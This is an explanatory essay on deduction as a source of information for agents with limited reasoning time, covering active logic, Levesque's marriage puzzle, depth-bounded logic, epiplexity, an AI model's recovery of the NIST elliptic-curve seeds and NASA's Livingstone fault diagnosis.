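# Deduction as a source of information for agents with limited time to reason

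## The argument and the terms it uses

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything, whether a person or a machine, that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do. Agents learn by observing and by working out what their observations imply. Lombrozo, in *Learning by thinking in natural and artificial minds*, calls the second "learning by thinking" and considers it a relatively neglected subject. This thinking takes time, and an agent often finds out which conclusion it needs only shortly before it has to act. Philosophers, logicians and computer scientists have all worked on parts of this problem. The argument that connects their work is that an agent needs good ways of reasoning before a question comes, since the question may come late.

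### Dudley and the train

In a stock example from research on reasoning under deadlines, a villain has tied Nell to a railway track, a train is coming, and Dudley must plan and carry out her rescue before the train arrives.

The computer scientist Drew McDermott first used these characters for a different purpose. In his version, from *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans* (McDermott 1982), Dudley is near enough to reach Nell, and the problem is logical. Once he adds a workable rescue to his picture of the future, it is no longer true that the train will hit her. That removes the reason for the rescue, so the program deletes the plan, and Nell is in danger again. *The Little Nell Problem* (Thomason 2016) traces the story to McDermott's 1982 paper, though some later researchers credit a 1978 article by McDermott. *Deadline-coupled real-time planning* (Kraus, Nirkhe and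 Perlis 1991) treated the rescue as a problem of limited time, and *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues 1997) worked through several versions of it in detail.

Suppose Dudley sees that the train is 3 km from Nell and knows that it travels at 60 km/h, so it will reach her in three minutes. Getting to her and freeing her takes two minutes, so he has one minute to decide what to do. If he spends 90 seconds finding a plan, he will be half a minute too late, however good the plan is. Nirkhe and colleagues compare this to a student in an exam who works out a whole problem in her head and then has no time to write it down.

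Dudley is a *bounded agent*, meaning he has limited time, memory and computing power. He starts with sense data, the sight of a shape on the line and perhaps some noise. He turns this into *propositions*, statements that are true or false, such as "the train is 3 km away". He then combines that proposition with the train's speed to conclude that the train will arrive in three minutes. This is *deduction*, which means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are true. The conclusion changes what he does, since with three minutes he should run to the track, but with thirty he might do better to fetch help. Deduction doesn't guarantee that the premises are true. If he has misjudged the distance, Nell may die even though his arithmetic is valid.

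Many formal theories of belief leave out the process of reasoning. They describe an agent that already knows everything its beliefs entail, an idealisation called *logical omniscience*. A logically omniscient Dudley would know about the three minutes as soon as he knew the distance and the speed. He would also have his rescue plan at once, so far as it follows from what he knows about ropes and running. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues suggest that "prescience" would be the better word, because such an agent already has all the conclusions that a real agent might draw later. They prefer to treat an inference as a kind of observation that comes from "inferential organs" instead of eyes and ears, though philosophers disagree about whether a conclusion can be new information for someone who already holds the premises.

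### A reasoner that counts its own time

Ordinary formal logic doesn't help an agent meet a deadline, because it covers whether a statement follows from the axioms but not how long the proof takes. In the 1980s Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis began work on an alternative, step-logic, which their group later renamed *active logic*. In this logic, reasoning proceeds in numbered steps, each of which is one tick of a clock. An agent that believes *a* and "*a* implies *b*" at step *i* comes to believe *b* only at step *i* + 1, after it has applied the rule. At every step it also holds a belief Now(*i*), "the time is *i*", which it replaces with Now(*i* + 1) at the next step. It can reason with this belief like any other. Dudley keeps a running estimate, *n*, of the steps his plan still needs for both thinking and acting, and checks that *i* + *n* does not exceed the deadline *d*. If it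 does, he stops work on that plan, at least for the time being.

In the simplest case that Nirkhe and colleagues ran as a program, Nell is 30 paces away and the train is due at step 50. Dudley reasons backwards from the goal. To get Nell out of danger he must pull her off the track; before that he must untie her, and before that he must run to her. He estimates that the plan will take 2 steps when it includes only the pull, 7 when he adds the untying, and 9 when he first adds the run. At step 5 the estimate rises to 38, because he has worked out that the run will take 30 steps. The plan should then finish at step 43, before the train is due, and Nell is safe by step 42.

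Dudley knew the distance from the start, and he observed nothing new between the estimate of 9 and the estimate of 38. But if the train had been due at step 40, the plan would have passed its early checks and turned out hopeless only when the run was added to the estimate. He would have learned from the increase that he should drop the plan and try something else.

The designers acknowledge that this bookkeeping is rough. The estimate leaves out the time Dudley will spend choosing between plans, because estimating that would also take time, which would need its own estimate, and so on. The clock counts this time as it passes. *Time-Situated Reasoning Within Tight Deadlines and Realistic Space and Computation Bounds* objects that hardly any earlier formal work allowed for the time it takes to plan how to plan. The basic version of active logic also lets Dudley apply every applicable rule in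 a single step, which Nirkhe and colleagues call unrealistic. To give him all the limits of a bounded agent, they add a short-term memory that holds a fixed number of beliefs and a cap on how much inference he can do per step.

An agent can sometimes save time by acting while it thinks, but acting uses up options. *A Formal Metareasoning Model of Concurrent Planning and Execution* (2023) gives the example of a traveller who can reach the airport by taxi or by commuter train. Boarding the train rules out the taxi, since there won't be time to come back for it, and if the traveller then fails to turn "take the train" into a complete route, he misses the flight. The same difficulty can arise even when the agent knows the facts. In *Concurrent Planning and Execution Using Dispatch-Dependent Values*, an automated system has to get a package across a rail network by 3 PM, using a fixed timetable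 that it knows in advance. It doesn't yet have a valid plan, and trains keep leaving while it looks for one.

### Questions that come late

Nirkhe and colleagues also describe a case in which Dudley doesn't know from the beginning what he needs to work out. He can see the ropes from where he stands, but not the knots. A clove hitch or a timber hitch takes two steps to untie. If he doesn't recognise the knot, he will have to cut the ropes, which takes eight. He could commit now to cutting, the slowest option. Instead he puts off the choice until he can look at the knot, allows for the worst case in his estimate and takes a knife with him.

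He learns the question "how do I undo this one?" only when he gets there, and he must answer it almost at once. Deducing the answer then is a *just-in-time deduction*, one whose question becomes known only shortly before its answer is needed. He takes the knife because of *advance reasoning*, which an agent does before it knows which question it will face.

Robot football follows the same pattern. Nowaczyk (2006), in *Learning and Planning of Situated Resource Bounded Agents*, points out that when a teammate has the ball, a robot need only find a good position and has computing time to spare. When the ball rolls towards it, the robot has no spare time and should already have plans for the most likely outcomes. But while it has time to plan, it doesn't yet know where the ball will come from.

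Without knowing that, the agent can still prepare a *reasoning strategy*, a general method for choosing which inferences to make, in what order, and when to stop. The importance of order and stopping is easy to underrate. Perlis (2016), in *Five Dimensions of Reasoning in the Wild*, maintains that even mathematicians spend less effort carrying out the steps of a proof than judging where they have got to, what to try next and whether they are making enough progress to continue. He complains that automated provers just push straight ahead without making these judgments, which an agent with a deadline needs to make.

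### Reward, prediction and logic

The argument took its present form in 2019, in an exchange among researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it is for an agent to reason and choose well. They disagreed about whether a theory of such agents needs logic. One view was that a hypothesis is good if it accurately predicts what the agent will perceive, and need not be treated as containing propositions with a logic of their own.

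The researcher who defended logic replied by asking why an agent should predict at all. The agent seeks reward, a score for how well it is doing. It could keep a set of strategies and track how much reward each one earns, without ever forecasting anything. Programmers do build learners like this, using model-free reinforcement learning. But this account seems incomplete, because an agent that predicts can learn a great deal by watching, before it has taken any action.

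The defence of logic compares three tasks: earning reward (task A), predicting perceptions (task B) and logic (task C). The agent cares about earning reward, but this may be hard to learn directly. Prediction is a very different activity, with plentiful feedback, but skill at it is still evidence of skill at acting, probably because both depend on the same world. For example, Dudley has never rescued anyone, so he has no rewards from past rescues to learn from, but he may well have watched a lot of trains. If he had to learn from reward alone, he would fail at several rescues before learning how to save Nell.

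The researcher expected the same of logic, although solving puzzles is no more like rescuing people than forecasting is. An agent can invent puzzles whenever it has time, and it can check many of the answers itself. If this practice improves its reasoning, the agent may respond sensibly to a kind of situation it has never observed, much as watching lets it respond sensibly to one in which it has never acted. The researcher suggested that an agent that picks up chess quickly has probably been learning from games it only imagined.

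This is an analogy, and its defender offered no precise conjecture. He also conceded that a learner judged only on reward might have strategies that make predictions internally, in which case a separate theory of prediction would add little beyond a better initial set of strategies. Another participant accepted the connection between prediction and reward but was not convinced that logic has one. An agent can learn from the world that its forecast was wrong, whereas a puzzle tests only its reasoning. If Dudley is excellent at puzzles but wrong about the speed of trains, he will be little help to Nell. Even under the defence of logic, an agent still needs a lot of ordinary experience to know what situation it is in.

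Urgency comes into the argument only in a summary that a reader posted in the comments. According to the summary, an agent that learns about the world only from reward feedback will earn less reward than it could. Deduction can give it more information, provided that it can get from sense data to a model of the world and from the model to propositions. Sometimes the agent will discover which deduction it needs only shortly before it needs the result, so the deduction has to be fast. The agent can use invented puzzles to find out which reasoning strategies are fast and reliable. The reader had a doubt about the puzzles, because an agent might instead prove bounds on how well its methods perform. Proving those bounds would also take logic, so the doubt is about how the agent should prepare, not whether it needs to.

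### The argument in numbered steps

With the older work on deadlines added, the argument runs as follows.

1. Reward feedback alone gives an agent little information about which actions are good.
2. The agent can state some of its observations as propositions.
3. A bounded agent has not drawn all the consequences of the propositions it accepts.
4. Drawing one of those consequences can change which action it should choose.
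5. Which consequence matters may depend on an observation that comes late.
6. When that happens, little time remains before the agent must act.
7. **Therefore** the agent needs fast, reliable reasoning strategies before it knows the question.

Premise 3 denies logical omniscience, and it is hard to dispute for any physical agent. Premises 5 and 6 supply the "before" in the conclusion, and they hold only in some situations. They hold for the knots and the rolling ball, but not for the plain version of the rescue, where Dudley knows his question from the start and is only short of time to answer it.

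The conclusion also doesn't strictly follow from the six premises. An agent could accept them all and prepare by storing answers, as Dudley partly does when he plans for each kind of knot and takes the knife. That is a good way to prepare for three possibilities. An agent needs a general strategy only when the possible questions are too many, or too unfamiliar, to answer one by one ahead of time.

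## A puzzle whose answer is already in its premises

An agent can have every fact it needs and still not have the answer. The computer scientist Hector Levesque devised a puzzle that shows this. Jack is looking at Anne, and Anne is looking at George. Jack is married and George is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The solver can choose "yes", "no" or "cannot be determined".

The answer is yes, whether or not Anne is married. If she is, then a married person, Anne, is looking at George, who is unmarried. If she isn't, then Jack, who is married, is looking at an unmarried person. Because the puzzle leaves out whether Anne is married, the solver can't tell whether Jack or Anne makes the answer yes, and may be tempted to choose "cannot be determined".

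The psychologists Maggie Toplak and Keith Stanovich used the puzzle in their 2002 research on this kind of reasoning, and by Stanovich's account more than 80% of people get it wrong. Most of them would presumably accept the explanation at once, so they have the facts and the logical ability they need. They just don't think to suppose something about Anne that they don't know and see what follows.

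### Why a valid conclusion scores zero

A solver who works out the "yes" seems to have learned something. On the standard philosophical measures of information, she hasn't. Rudolf Carnap and Yehoshua Bar-Hillel developed this approach in the early 1950s, on the principle that a statement is more informative the less probable it is. The philosophers D’Agostino and Floridi (2009), in *The enduring scandal of deduction*, give two such measures, where Pr(P) is the probability of P before any evidence comes in:

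CONT(P) = 1 − Pr(P)

INF(P) = −log Pr(P)

CONT is the share of the possibilities that the statement rules out. INF is the negative logarithm of the statement's probability, measured in bits if the logarithm is to base 2. A statement with a probability of 1/2 carries one bit, and one with a probability of 1/8 carries three.

If we take as given who is looking at whom, there are eight possible combinations, because Jack, Anne and George can each be married or unmarried. We assume that these are equally likely. "Jack is married and George is not" is true in two of the eight, so its probability is 1/4, its CONT is 3/4 and its INF is 2 bits. "A married person is looking at an unmarried one" is true in four of the eight, so its CONT is 1/2 and its INF is 1 bit. But the premises already rule out six combinations, including all four that the conclusion rules out, so someone who has the premises gains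 nothing by adding the conclusion.

The same goes for any valid deduction. If Q follows from P₁ to Pₙ, then the sentence "if P₁ and … and Pₙ, then Q" is a tautology, meaning that it is true in every possible situation. Its probability is 1, which makes CONT 0 and INF −log 1 = 0. A mathematician who spends ten years proving a theorem from a set of axioms also scores zero. (Contradictions get the highest score of all, because their probability is 0. Carnap and Bar-Hillel noticed this and accepted it, remarking that a self-contradictory sentence is "too informative to be true".)

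In 1973 the philosopher Jaakko Hintikka called this the *scandal of deduction*. C. D. Broad had described the unsolved problems about induction as a scandal of philosophy, and Hintikka thought deduction had one just as bad. He asked what the point of logic and mathematics is if deduction gives us no new information. The worry is older than Hintikka. D'Agostino's *Semantic Information and the Trivialization of Logic* (2013) quotes a dilemma from a textbook by Morris Cohen and Ernest Nagel: if the premises don't contain the conclusion, the inference isn't valid, and if the conclusion is no different from the premises, the inference is useless.

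### Is the novelty only in the mind?

Carl Hempel accepted that deduction adds nothing. In 1945 he gave the example of someone who concludes "this figure is a triangle" from "this figure is a right triangle", and so repeats part of what she has already asserted. He thought every proof was like this, and that Pythagoras's theorem may be "psychologically new" to someone who hadn't noticed that the axioms contain it but isn't objectively new. Hintikka replied that this would make deduction a kind of therapy that helps people see what is already in front of them, and he doubted philosophers would accept that description of mathematics.

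For Levesque's puzzle, though, Hempel's view is quite plausible. The solver could list the eight combinations, cross out the six that don't fit and read off the answer. Ludwig Wittgenstein hoped for a notation so clear that one could tell by inspection whether any conclusion follows. A truth table comes close, since it lists every combination of true and false for the statements involved.

But a truth table doubles in length with each new statement. With 100 statements it has about 10³⁰ rows, and a computer that checked a billion rows a second would take about 40 trillion years to check them all. Cleverer methods solve many large problems quickly, but no one knows a method that is fast on all of them. Stephen Cook showed in 1971 that a fast method for this problem would yield fast methods for a large family of other hard problems, and most computer scientists expect that no such method exists.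 D'Agostino and Floridi use this against Hempel and Wittgenstein. They argue that if no procedure could extract the conclusion in a practical amount of time, a machine would face the same difficulty as a person, so human psychology doesn't explain it.

Hintikka's own solution was to distinguish *depth information*, which Carnap and Bar-Hillel had measured, from *surface information*, the part that a reasoner can compute. Deduction never increases depth information, but it can increase surface information. He was mainly interested in first-order logic, the logic of "every" and "some", for which no mechanical procedure can decide in every case whether a conclusion follows. In his account, surface information grows when an argument brings in new individuals, much as a geometer adds a point to a diagram to complete a proof.

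Levesque's puzzle needs no new individuals and can be stated entirely in *propositional logic*, which deals only with whole statements and words such as "and", "or", "if" and "not". Hintikka held that propositional inferences are uninformative because a mechanical procedure will always settle them eventually. On his account, the solver learns nothing from the puzzle's conclusion, even though more than four people in five fail to reach it. D'Agostino and Floridi object that a measure of information should let us review what we know in practice, which we can't do with a procedure that takes trillions of years.

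### Virtual information and what it costs

D'Agostino and Floridi keep Hintikka's idea of levels but apply it inside propositional logic. They start with rules that use only information the reasoner already has, such as inferring Q from "P or Q" and "not P", or from "if P then Q" and P. They compare such steps to the easy moves in sudoku, where the numbers already on the grid leave only one possibility for a cell. Reasoning that uses only such steps has depth 0. They prove that a computer can decide whether a conclusion follows at depth 0 in quadratic time, so doubling the length of the problem quadruples the upper limit on the time.

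These rules aren't enough for the puzzle. Let P be "Anne is married", Q "Anne is unmarried" and R "a married person is looking at an unmarried one". The solver has "P or Q", "if P then R" and "if Q then R". She can't use either conditional without its antecedent, and she can't get either antecedent from "P or Q" without ruling out the other. So she has to suppose that Anne is married, derive R, drop the supposition, suppose that Anne is unmarried and derive R again.

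What she supposes about Anne is *virtual information*, a temporary assumption that the premises don't contain. (The phrase comes from physics, where virtual particles appear and vanish almost at once.) A proof that needs suppositions, but never one inside another, has depth 1, and this is where the puzzle belongs. The depth rises by one each time the reasoner has to make a further supposition while an earlier one is still in force. At depth k, for a problem n symbols long, the upper limit on the time is a multiple of n^(2k+2). For a problem of 1,000 symbols, leaving out the constant multiple, the limits are:

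| Depth | Limit on steps | Steps for n = 1,000 | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | n² | 10⁶ | a thousandth of a second |
| 1 | n⁴ | 10¹² | about 17 minutes |
| 2 | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ | about 32 years |

These are worst cases, and many problems of that length would take far less time. With no limit on depth, the system becomes ordinary propositional logic, and the upper bound on time becomes exponential.

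The scale is useful to an agent that doesn't yet know what it will have to work out. If it decides in advance to stay at depth 0 or 1, it knows the longest that a question of a given size could take. But it will miss some conclusions that follow from the premises.

The depth of a proof also depends on the reasoner's strategy. If a fourth person, Bill, stands between Anne and George, so that Anne is looking at Bill and Bill is looking at George, and we aren't told whether Bill is married, the answer is still yes. A solver who works by cases splits on Anne and then, in the case where Anne is married, splits again on Bill. She could instead suppose that no married person is looking at an unmarried one. Since Jack is married, Anne must be too, and therefore Bill and then George, which contradicts the premise that George is unmarried. This takes one supposition however long the line of people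 is, so a strategy that tries refutation first would do very well on puzzles of this kind.

D'Agostino and Floridi consider a version of their basic logic that allows refutation, which would put the original puzzle at the bottom level. They decide against it because its inferences can't always be chained. If A leads to B, and A and B together lead to C, they want A alone to lead to C, but this can fail with a single round of refutation. The requirement seems reasonable for a logic, though an agent with little time to reason might not care about it.

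### Objections and a later reply

One objection is that the account replaces logical omniscience with a smaller version of it. It counts everything at depth 0 as uninformative, as if the agent already had it, even though working it out can take quadratic time. A chain of ten thousand statements, "if P₁ then P₂", "if P₂ then P₃" and so on, is entirely at depth 0. But an agent running on active logic advances one link per tick of its clock, so it needs about ten thousand ticks to get from P₁ to the end. If it has only fifty, it won't reach the last link.

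D'Agostino and Floridi say that the distinction between feasible and infeasible applies to classes of problems, not to single examples. This answers the objection as a point about logic, but it doesn't help an agent with a deadline, which needs to count the steps in a single example.

A defender of ordinary logic might also complain that this account changes the meaning of "or". In the standard systems, reasoning by cases is part of what defines the word, so someone who accepts "P or Q" but can't reason by cases hasn't fully understood it. The reply is that someone can have the information "P or Q" without having the information P or the information Q, as often happens in a database, and that to reason by cases they must imagine knowing more than they do. It is hard to see a neutral way to settle what "or" means, but reasoning by cases takes extra work on either view.

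Floridi has elsewhere defended something close to the old position. A tautology has a probability of 1, so hearing it adds nothing to what a person knows, and we may as well treat her as already having it. If someone tells a traveller that her train either does or doesn't leave at 10:30, she learns nothing. D'Agostino replies that this works only because the example is easy. When a tautology is hard to recognise, the traveller has no practical way to tell it from an informative statement. And when a conclusion is hard to derive, learning that it follows may change what she decides to do. He therefore proposes that anyone who grasps a sentence should be able to tell, in practice, whether she has the information that it is true, the information that it is false, or neither, a requirement the classical measures don't meet.

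None of this explains why so many people get the puzzle wrong. Depth measures computation, and the puzzle, with three people and one supposition, is trivial for a computer. D'Agostino and Floridi offer no data on whether depth corresponds to what people find difficult.

### Information for an observer with limited time

Information theory has the same problem. In Claude Shannon's theory, entropy is the average number of bits needed to identify an outcome, and no deterministic calculation can increase it.

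An RSA key, which people use to encrypt and sign messages, includes a public number N that is the product of two secret primes. In a toy example, N might be 8,633, which is 89 × 97, but a typical real N has 617 digits. A whole number has only one factorisation into primes, so the entropy of the two primes given N is zero. Yet if N is large enough, nobody without the private key knows the primes, and anyone who worked them out could read the encrypted messages.

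Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, propose measures that depend on how much time the observer has. Take some random data X and a time limit T. Among all the programs P that can assign probabilities to the data within the limit, let P* be the one that minimises

|P| + E[log 1/P(X)]

Here |P| is the length of the program in bits, and the second term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data with the program's help. They then define

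epiplexity: S_T(X) = |P*|

time-bounded entropy: H_T(X) = E[log 1/P*(X)]

Epiplexity is the amount of structure the observer can use within the time limit, and time-bounded entropy is the amount of information that still looks random. A string like 010101… scores low on both. Coin flips have high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, since no program predicts them much better than guessing.

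Given a randomly chosen RSA number N, its prime factors have high time-bounded entropy but zero Shannon entropy. N has to be chosen randomly because a short program could have the factors of one particular number written into it. The order of the data also matters. An observer with limited time who sees the two primes first can multiply them to predict N, but can't predict the primes after seeing only N.

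A calculation can therefore increase this kind of entropy. Finzi and colleagues prove this for secure pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that no fast test can distinguish from coin flips. If the key has k bits and the string has n, the increase is close to n − k. A generator that turned a 256-bit key into a million-bit string would add nearly a million bits of apparent randomness without any new input.

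Apparent randomness isn't much use to an agent, so Finzi and colleagues' experiment with cellular automata is more interesting. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. The researchers filled a row of 64 cells at random, applied a rule 48 times, and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. They did this for three of the 256 possible rules, with a dataset of 100 million tokens. In every case the first row determines the last, so a logically omniscient observer would have nothing to learn.

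Rule 15 flips the cells and shifts them one place at each step. The models learned this quickly, so time-bounded entropy and epiplexity were both low. They made no progress on rule 30, whose output looked like noise to them, so it had high time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces complicated but partly predictable patterns, and the models kept improving on it as they got more computing power. It had moderate time-bounded entropy and high epiplexity. The three programs are very similar and ran for the same number of steps, but only rule 54 produced much structure for the models to learn.

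These are estimates from training neural networks, since nobody can search through every possible program. High epiplexity doesn't make the structure useful, as Finzi and colleagues stress, but it shows that a bounded observer can learn something from the output of a calculation it could in principle have done itself. Finzi and colleagues make the same point about a chess program that learns only from the rules and its own games.

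In another of their experiments, a model had to predict the result of four steps of rule 30 on 32 cells, with h of the starting bits hidden. The computing power it needed grew exponentially with h, as expected if it were trying all 2^h possibilities and discarding those that didn't fit. That method is reasoning by cases again, with one supposition for each hidden bit.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

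Deduction can teach an agent about the world when its premises come from observation, as well as about logic and numbers, as in the examples of puzzles, factors and automata. For example, in October 2026 an AI model used published numbers to work out what somebody's computer had been doing in the summer of 1997.

The US standards body NIST adopted a set of elliptic curves in 2000, equations that now underlie many of the digital signatures on the web. The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda explains that whoever generated each curve scrambled an arbitrary number, called a seed, with a standard function and derived some of the curve's parameters from the result. The National Security Agency (NSA) supplied the seeds and never explained where they came from, so some people suspected it had picked seeds that gave it a back door.

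According to the best available account, an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, made the seeds by scrambling a joke phrase. Schneier (2023) reports in *Bounty to Recover NIST's Elliptic Curve Seeds* that Solinas later tried to reconstruct them but had forgotten the phrase. He died in 2023, and that year Valsorda organised a reward for anyone who could recover the phrase.

Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (October 2026) reports that an employee asked an internal research model how the seeds were generated, without giving it any hints, and the model found the answer in under half an hour. According to Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026), the model set the joke phrase aside and guessed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. It wrote a scanner that compared 34 generator combinations with the published seeds.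 In several seeds, the leading bit of every 32-bit block was zero, a pattern that is typical of a generator called lrand48 and had a 1 in 5,810 probability of occurring by chance.

That was a good clue but not a proof. If each of the 34 combinations had the same chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one would be about 1 in 170. The premises didn't entail that the NSA had used lrand48, and no amount of deduction from the seeds alone would have produced the idea.

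The model worked out the rest by deduction. If the seeds came from lrand48, the generator must have passed through particular internal states. The model recovered these states, using a mathematical technique called lattice reduction when the seeds preserved only a few bits of each output. It then ran the generator backwards to its starting values, each of which was a clock time between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed of P-256, one of the most widely used curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997.

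news.at's *P-256 und die NSA* reports that the recovered states reproduce all 160 bits of their seeds, and Enter.co's *Curvas ECDSA* counts ten complete matches. Luck can't explain this. There are about 2³² possible starting times, and even with a million candidates for each, that makes roughly 2⁵² possible outputs, against 2¹⁶⁰ possible seeds. The chance of hitting any one seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³². Valsorda reproduced the result in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed* (October 2026).

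The computation proves only that lrand48, started at a certain value, produces a certain number. We have to infer that someone at the NSA actually ran it that way, but ten exact matches and ten plausible dates make that hard to doubt. This matters for whether to trust the curves, because a deliberate back door is much less likely if the seeds came from a clock and a standard generator. A back door isn't completely ruled out, since Enter.co notes that nobody yet knows why the program passed over some curves that look valid, and the origin of one other seed is still unexplained.

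Everything the model needed had been public since 2000. People lacked the right hypothesis, and faster computers wouldn't have helped them while they searched for a phrase that had probably never existed. The case shows how much a bounded agent can learn from old observations. But no one needed the answer by a particular date, so the argument for just-in-time deduction needs other support for its claim of urgency.

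### When the premises are wrong

A valid deduction can reach a false conclusion if one of its premises is false, and an agent that relies on its senses will get some of its premises wrong. Suppose a conclusion needs ten independent premises, each with a 95% chance of being true. The chance that all ten are true is 0.95¹⁰, about 60%. With twenty premises, it falls to 36%. To be 95% sure of all ten, the agent would need to be about 99.5% sure of each.

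If the premises aren't independent, the chance that all ten are true can be anywhere from 50%, when no two errors ever occur together, to 95%, when the errors always occur together. That chance is only a lower limit on the probability of the conclusion, which may be true even if a premise is false. In Levesque's puzzle, suppose the solver is 95% sure that Jack is married and 95% sure that George isn't, and that all three people's marital statuses are independent. The probability that both premises are true is about 90%. But the answer "yes" has a probability of 95%, whatever the chance that Anne is married, because only George's status matters if she is married and only Jack's matters if she isn't.

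This doubt remains even when the agent has finished reasoning. If it has to stop halfway, it also has to assign a probability to a conclusion it hasn't reached. Sometimes, though, it can check all its premises at once by comparing the conclusion with something it has observed. If the model had been wrong about the generator or the order of the bytes, its calculation would almost certainly not have reproduced the seeds.

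## A spacecraft that worked out its own faults

Unlike the search for the elliptic-curve seeds, dealing with a fault on a spacecraft often has a deadline. NASA's Cassini probe had to fire its engine at the right time to enter orbit around Saturn, and its engineers couldn't plan on helping because the planet would block contact. If a valve jammed during the manoeuvre, the onboard computers would have to find the fault and a way round it.

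In the mid-1990s, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center wrote a program called Livingstone to do this kind of work. *A Model-based Approach to Reactive Self-Configuring Systems* (Williams and Nayak, 1996) describes how it works. Livingstone became one of the three parts of the Remote Agent, an artificial intelligence system that ran the Deep Space 1 probe for part of a week in May 1999. A planner turned the mission's goals into a schedule, an executive sent commands to carry it out, and Livingstone compared the commands with the sensor readings to work out the state of the hardware.

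Some researchers thought this couldn't be done quickly enough. Philip Agre and David Chapman wrote in 1987 that for a system that must react at once, "proving theorems is out of the question". They thought the designers should do the reasoning beforehand and build the responses into the machine. Muscettola, Nayak and colleagues (1998) reply in *The New Millennium Remote Agent* that a long mission has far too many possible combinations of faults for designers to do this.

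### From readings to propositions

Livingstone reasons only with propositions, so it can't use a reading such as 0.3 amps directly. Small programs called monitors first sort each reading into one of a few classes. A current reading is classed as "zero" or "non-zero", and a pressure reading as "low", "nominal" or "high".

This discards most of the detail. Muscettola and colleagues found such rough descriptions good enough for diagnosis and easier to maintain than exact equations, though critics had called them too general for practical use. If the engineers fit a valve that gives slightly more thrust, they only need to change the number that counts as nominal, not the model. A rough model can identify a failed thruster from the direction the spacecraft is drifting, but it can't predict how well the spacecraft will fly without that thruster.

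The model lists the *modes* of each component, which are the ways it can work or fail. A valve can be open, closed, stuck open or stuck closed. The model also includes statements of what must be true in each mode, such as "if the valve is closed, the flow through it is zero". Other statements cover changes of mode. For example, an open valve that receives the command "close" will be closed at the next step unless it fails. Each failure has a probability and each command has a cost.

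Many components also have a mode called "unknown", which fits any behaviour, so Livingstone can infer that a part has broken in a way nobody foresaw.

### Two valves and a flow sensor

Suppose fuel can reach an engine through valve A or valve B, and a single sensor measures the flow after the two pipes join. The executive has opened A and kept B closed as a spare. In this simplified example, each component can fail in only one way, independently of the others. Valve A is stuck closed with probability 0.02, valve B is stuck closed with probability 0.01, and the sensor is stuck at "no flow" with probability 0.005. The monitor reports "no flow".

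Livingstone starts with the most probable combination of modes, in which everything works. If A works, fuel is flowing, and if the sensor works too, the monitor should report a flow. It doesn't, so the combination is impossible. The program then looks up which assumptions it used to reach this contradiction, and finds "A works" and "the sensor works", but nothing about B. A set of assumptions that can't all be true is a *conflict*, and it rules out every combination that contains it.

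| Combination | Probability before the reading | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Everything works | 0.9653 | Contradicts the reading |
| Only A has failed | 0.0197 | Fits |
| Only B has failed | 0.0098 | Contains the same conflict |
| Only the sensor has failed | 0.0049 | Fits |

The other four combinations involve at least two failures and have a total probability of about 0.0003. Livingstone next tries a failure of A alone, the most probable combination that doesn't contain the conflict. This predicts "no flow", so it becomes the leading diagnosis after two checks. The program never has to check a failure of B alone, even though that was more probable at the start than a failure of the sensor.

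The combinations that fit the reading have a total probability of 0.0249. Dividing each one's probability by that total gives a 79% chance that only A has failed and about a 19% chance that only the sensor has. This works because each of those combinations entails the reading. If a component is in the "unknown" mode, the model may neither entail the reading nor exclude it, and Williams and Nayak say the probability is then difficult to estimate.

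Deduction establishes only that A or the sensor has failed. A is the leading diagnosis because it is more likely to have failed. If the sensor's chance of failure were 0.05 instead of 0.005, the deduction would be the same, but the leading diagnosis would be the sensor. Even if all the figures are right, blaming A alone will be wrong about one time in five.

A second search looks for a repair. It uses the same model but tries commands instead of modes, starting with those that use up the least, until it finds one that should restore the flow. Here it would open B. On Cassini this order mattered more, because some of the engine's valves worked by an explosive charge and could change position only once.

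If the sensor still reports "no flow" after B opens, the leading diagnosis becomes a failed sensor, which is now about 24 times as probable as two stuck valves. Livingstone can switch diagnoses because it keeps several likely explanations instead of just one. A spacecraft carries few sensors because each adds weight, so the readings often fit more than one explanation.

### How Livingstone saved time

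With three components there are only eight combinations. Williams and Nayak also tested Livingstone on a simulated spacecraft, a smaller version of Cassini, as it entered orbit around Saturn. That model had 80 components with an average of 3.5 modes each, allowing up to about 10⁴³ combinations. Its logical description had 11,101 clauses, or separate statements. In seven failure scenarios, the search checked 4 to 16 combinations to find its diagnoses. This took 1.5 to 5.5 seconds on a workstation of the time, and finding a repair took another 1.6 to 6.1 seconds.

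The conflicts accounted for most of the reduction in the number of combinations Livingstone had to check. The program also saved time on each check by using only *unit propagation*, which rules out alternatives in an "or" statement until one is left. D'Agostino and Floridi place this easy step at depth 0. Each combination Livingstone tried was a supposition, but it made no further suppositions while checking one. It also looked only one step ahead.

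The program also saved work by keeping old conclusions. Suppose it has assumed that a valve is closed and has drawn a long series of conclusions from the lack of flow through it. It now considers whether the valve is stuck closed. The older method withdraws "closed", then "no flow" and everything that depends on it, and then has to derive nearly all of it again from "stuck closed". The method in Nayak and Williams's *Fast Context Switching in Real-Time Propositional Reasoning* (1997) adds "stuck closed" before it removes "closed", so "no flow" always has a reason and the later conclusions stay in place. According to a University of Washington lecture slide, *ITMS = Incremental LTMS*, this often gave an improvement of 80%, and in the worst of 387 cases it was 5% slower.

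The time needed for a diagnosis still varied a good deal between problems. Williams and Nayak ran the diagnosis program on a standard set of electronic circuits, using a different workstation. A circuit with 3,512 components took 62 seconds, but one with 1,669 components took 113 seconds, so an agent with a deadline couldn't predict the time from the size of the problem alone.

### What Livingstone could miss

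*Remote Agent Experiment* (Bernard, Dorais and colleagues, 2000) calls Livingstone's search algorithms "sound and complete", which would mean that they return only correct answers and never miss one. Williams and Nayak are more cautious. They prove that the search will produce every combination that passes its check, in order of probability, but they describe the program's method of working out possible states and commands as "sound but potentially incomplete".

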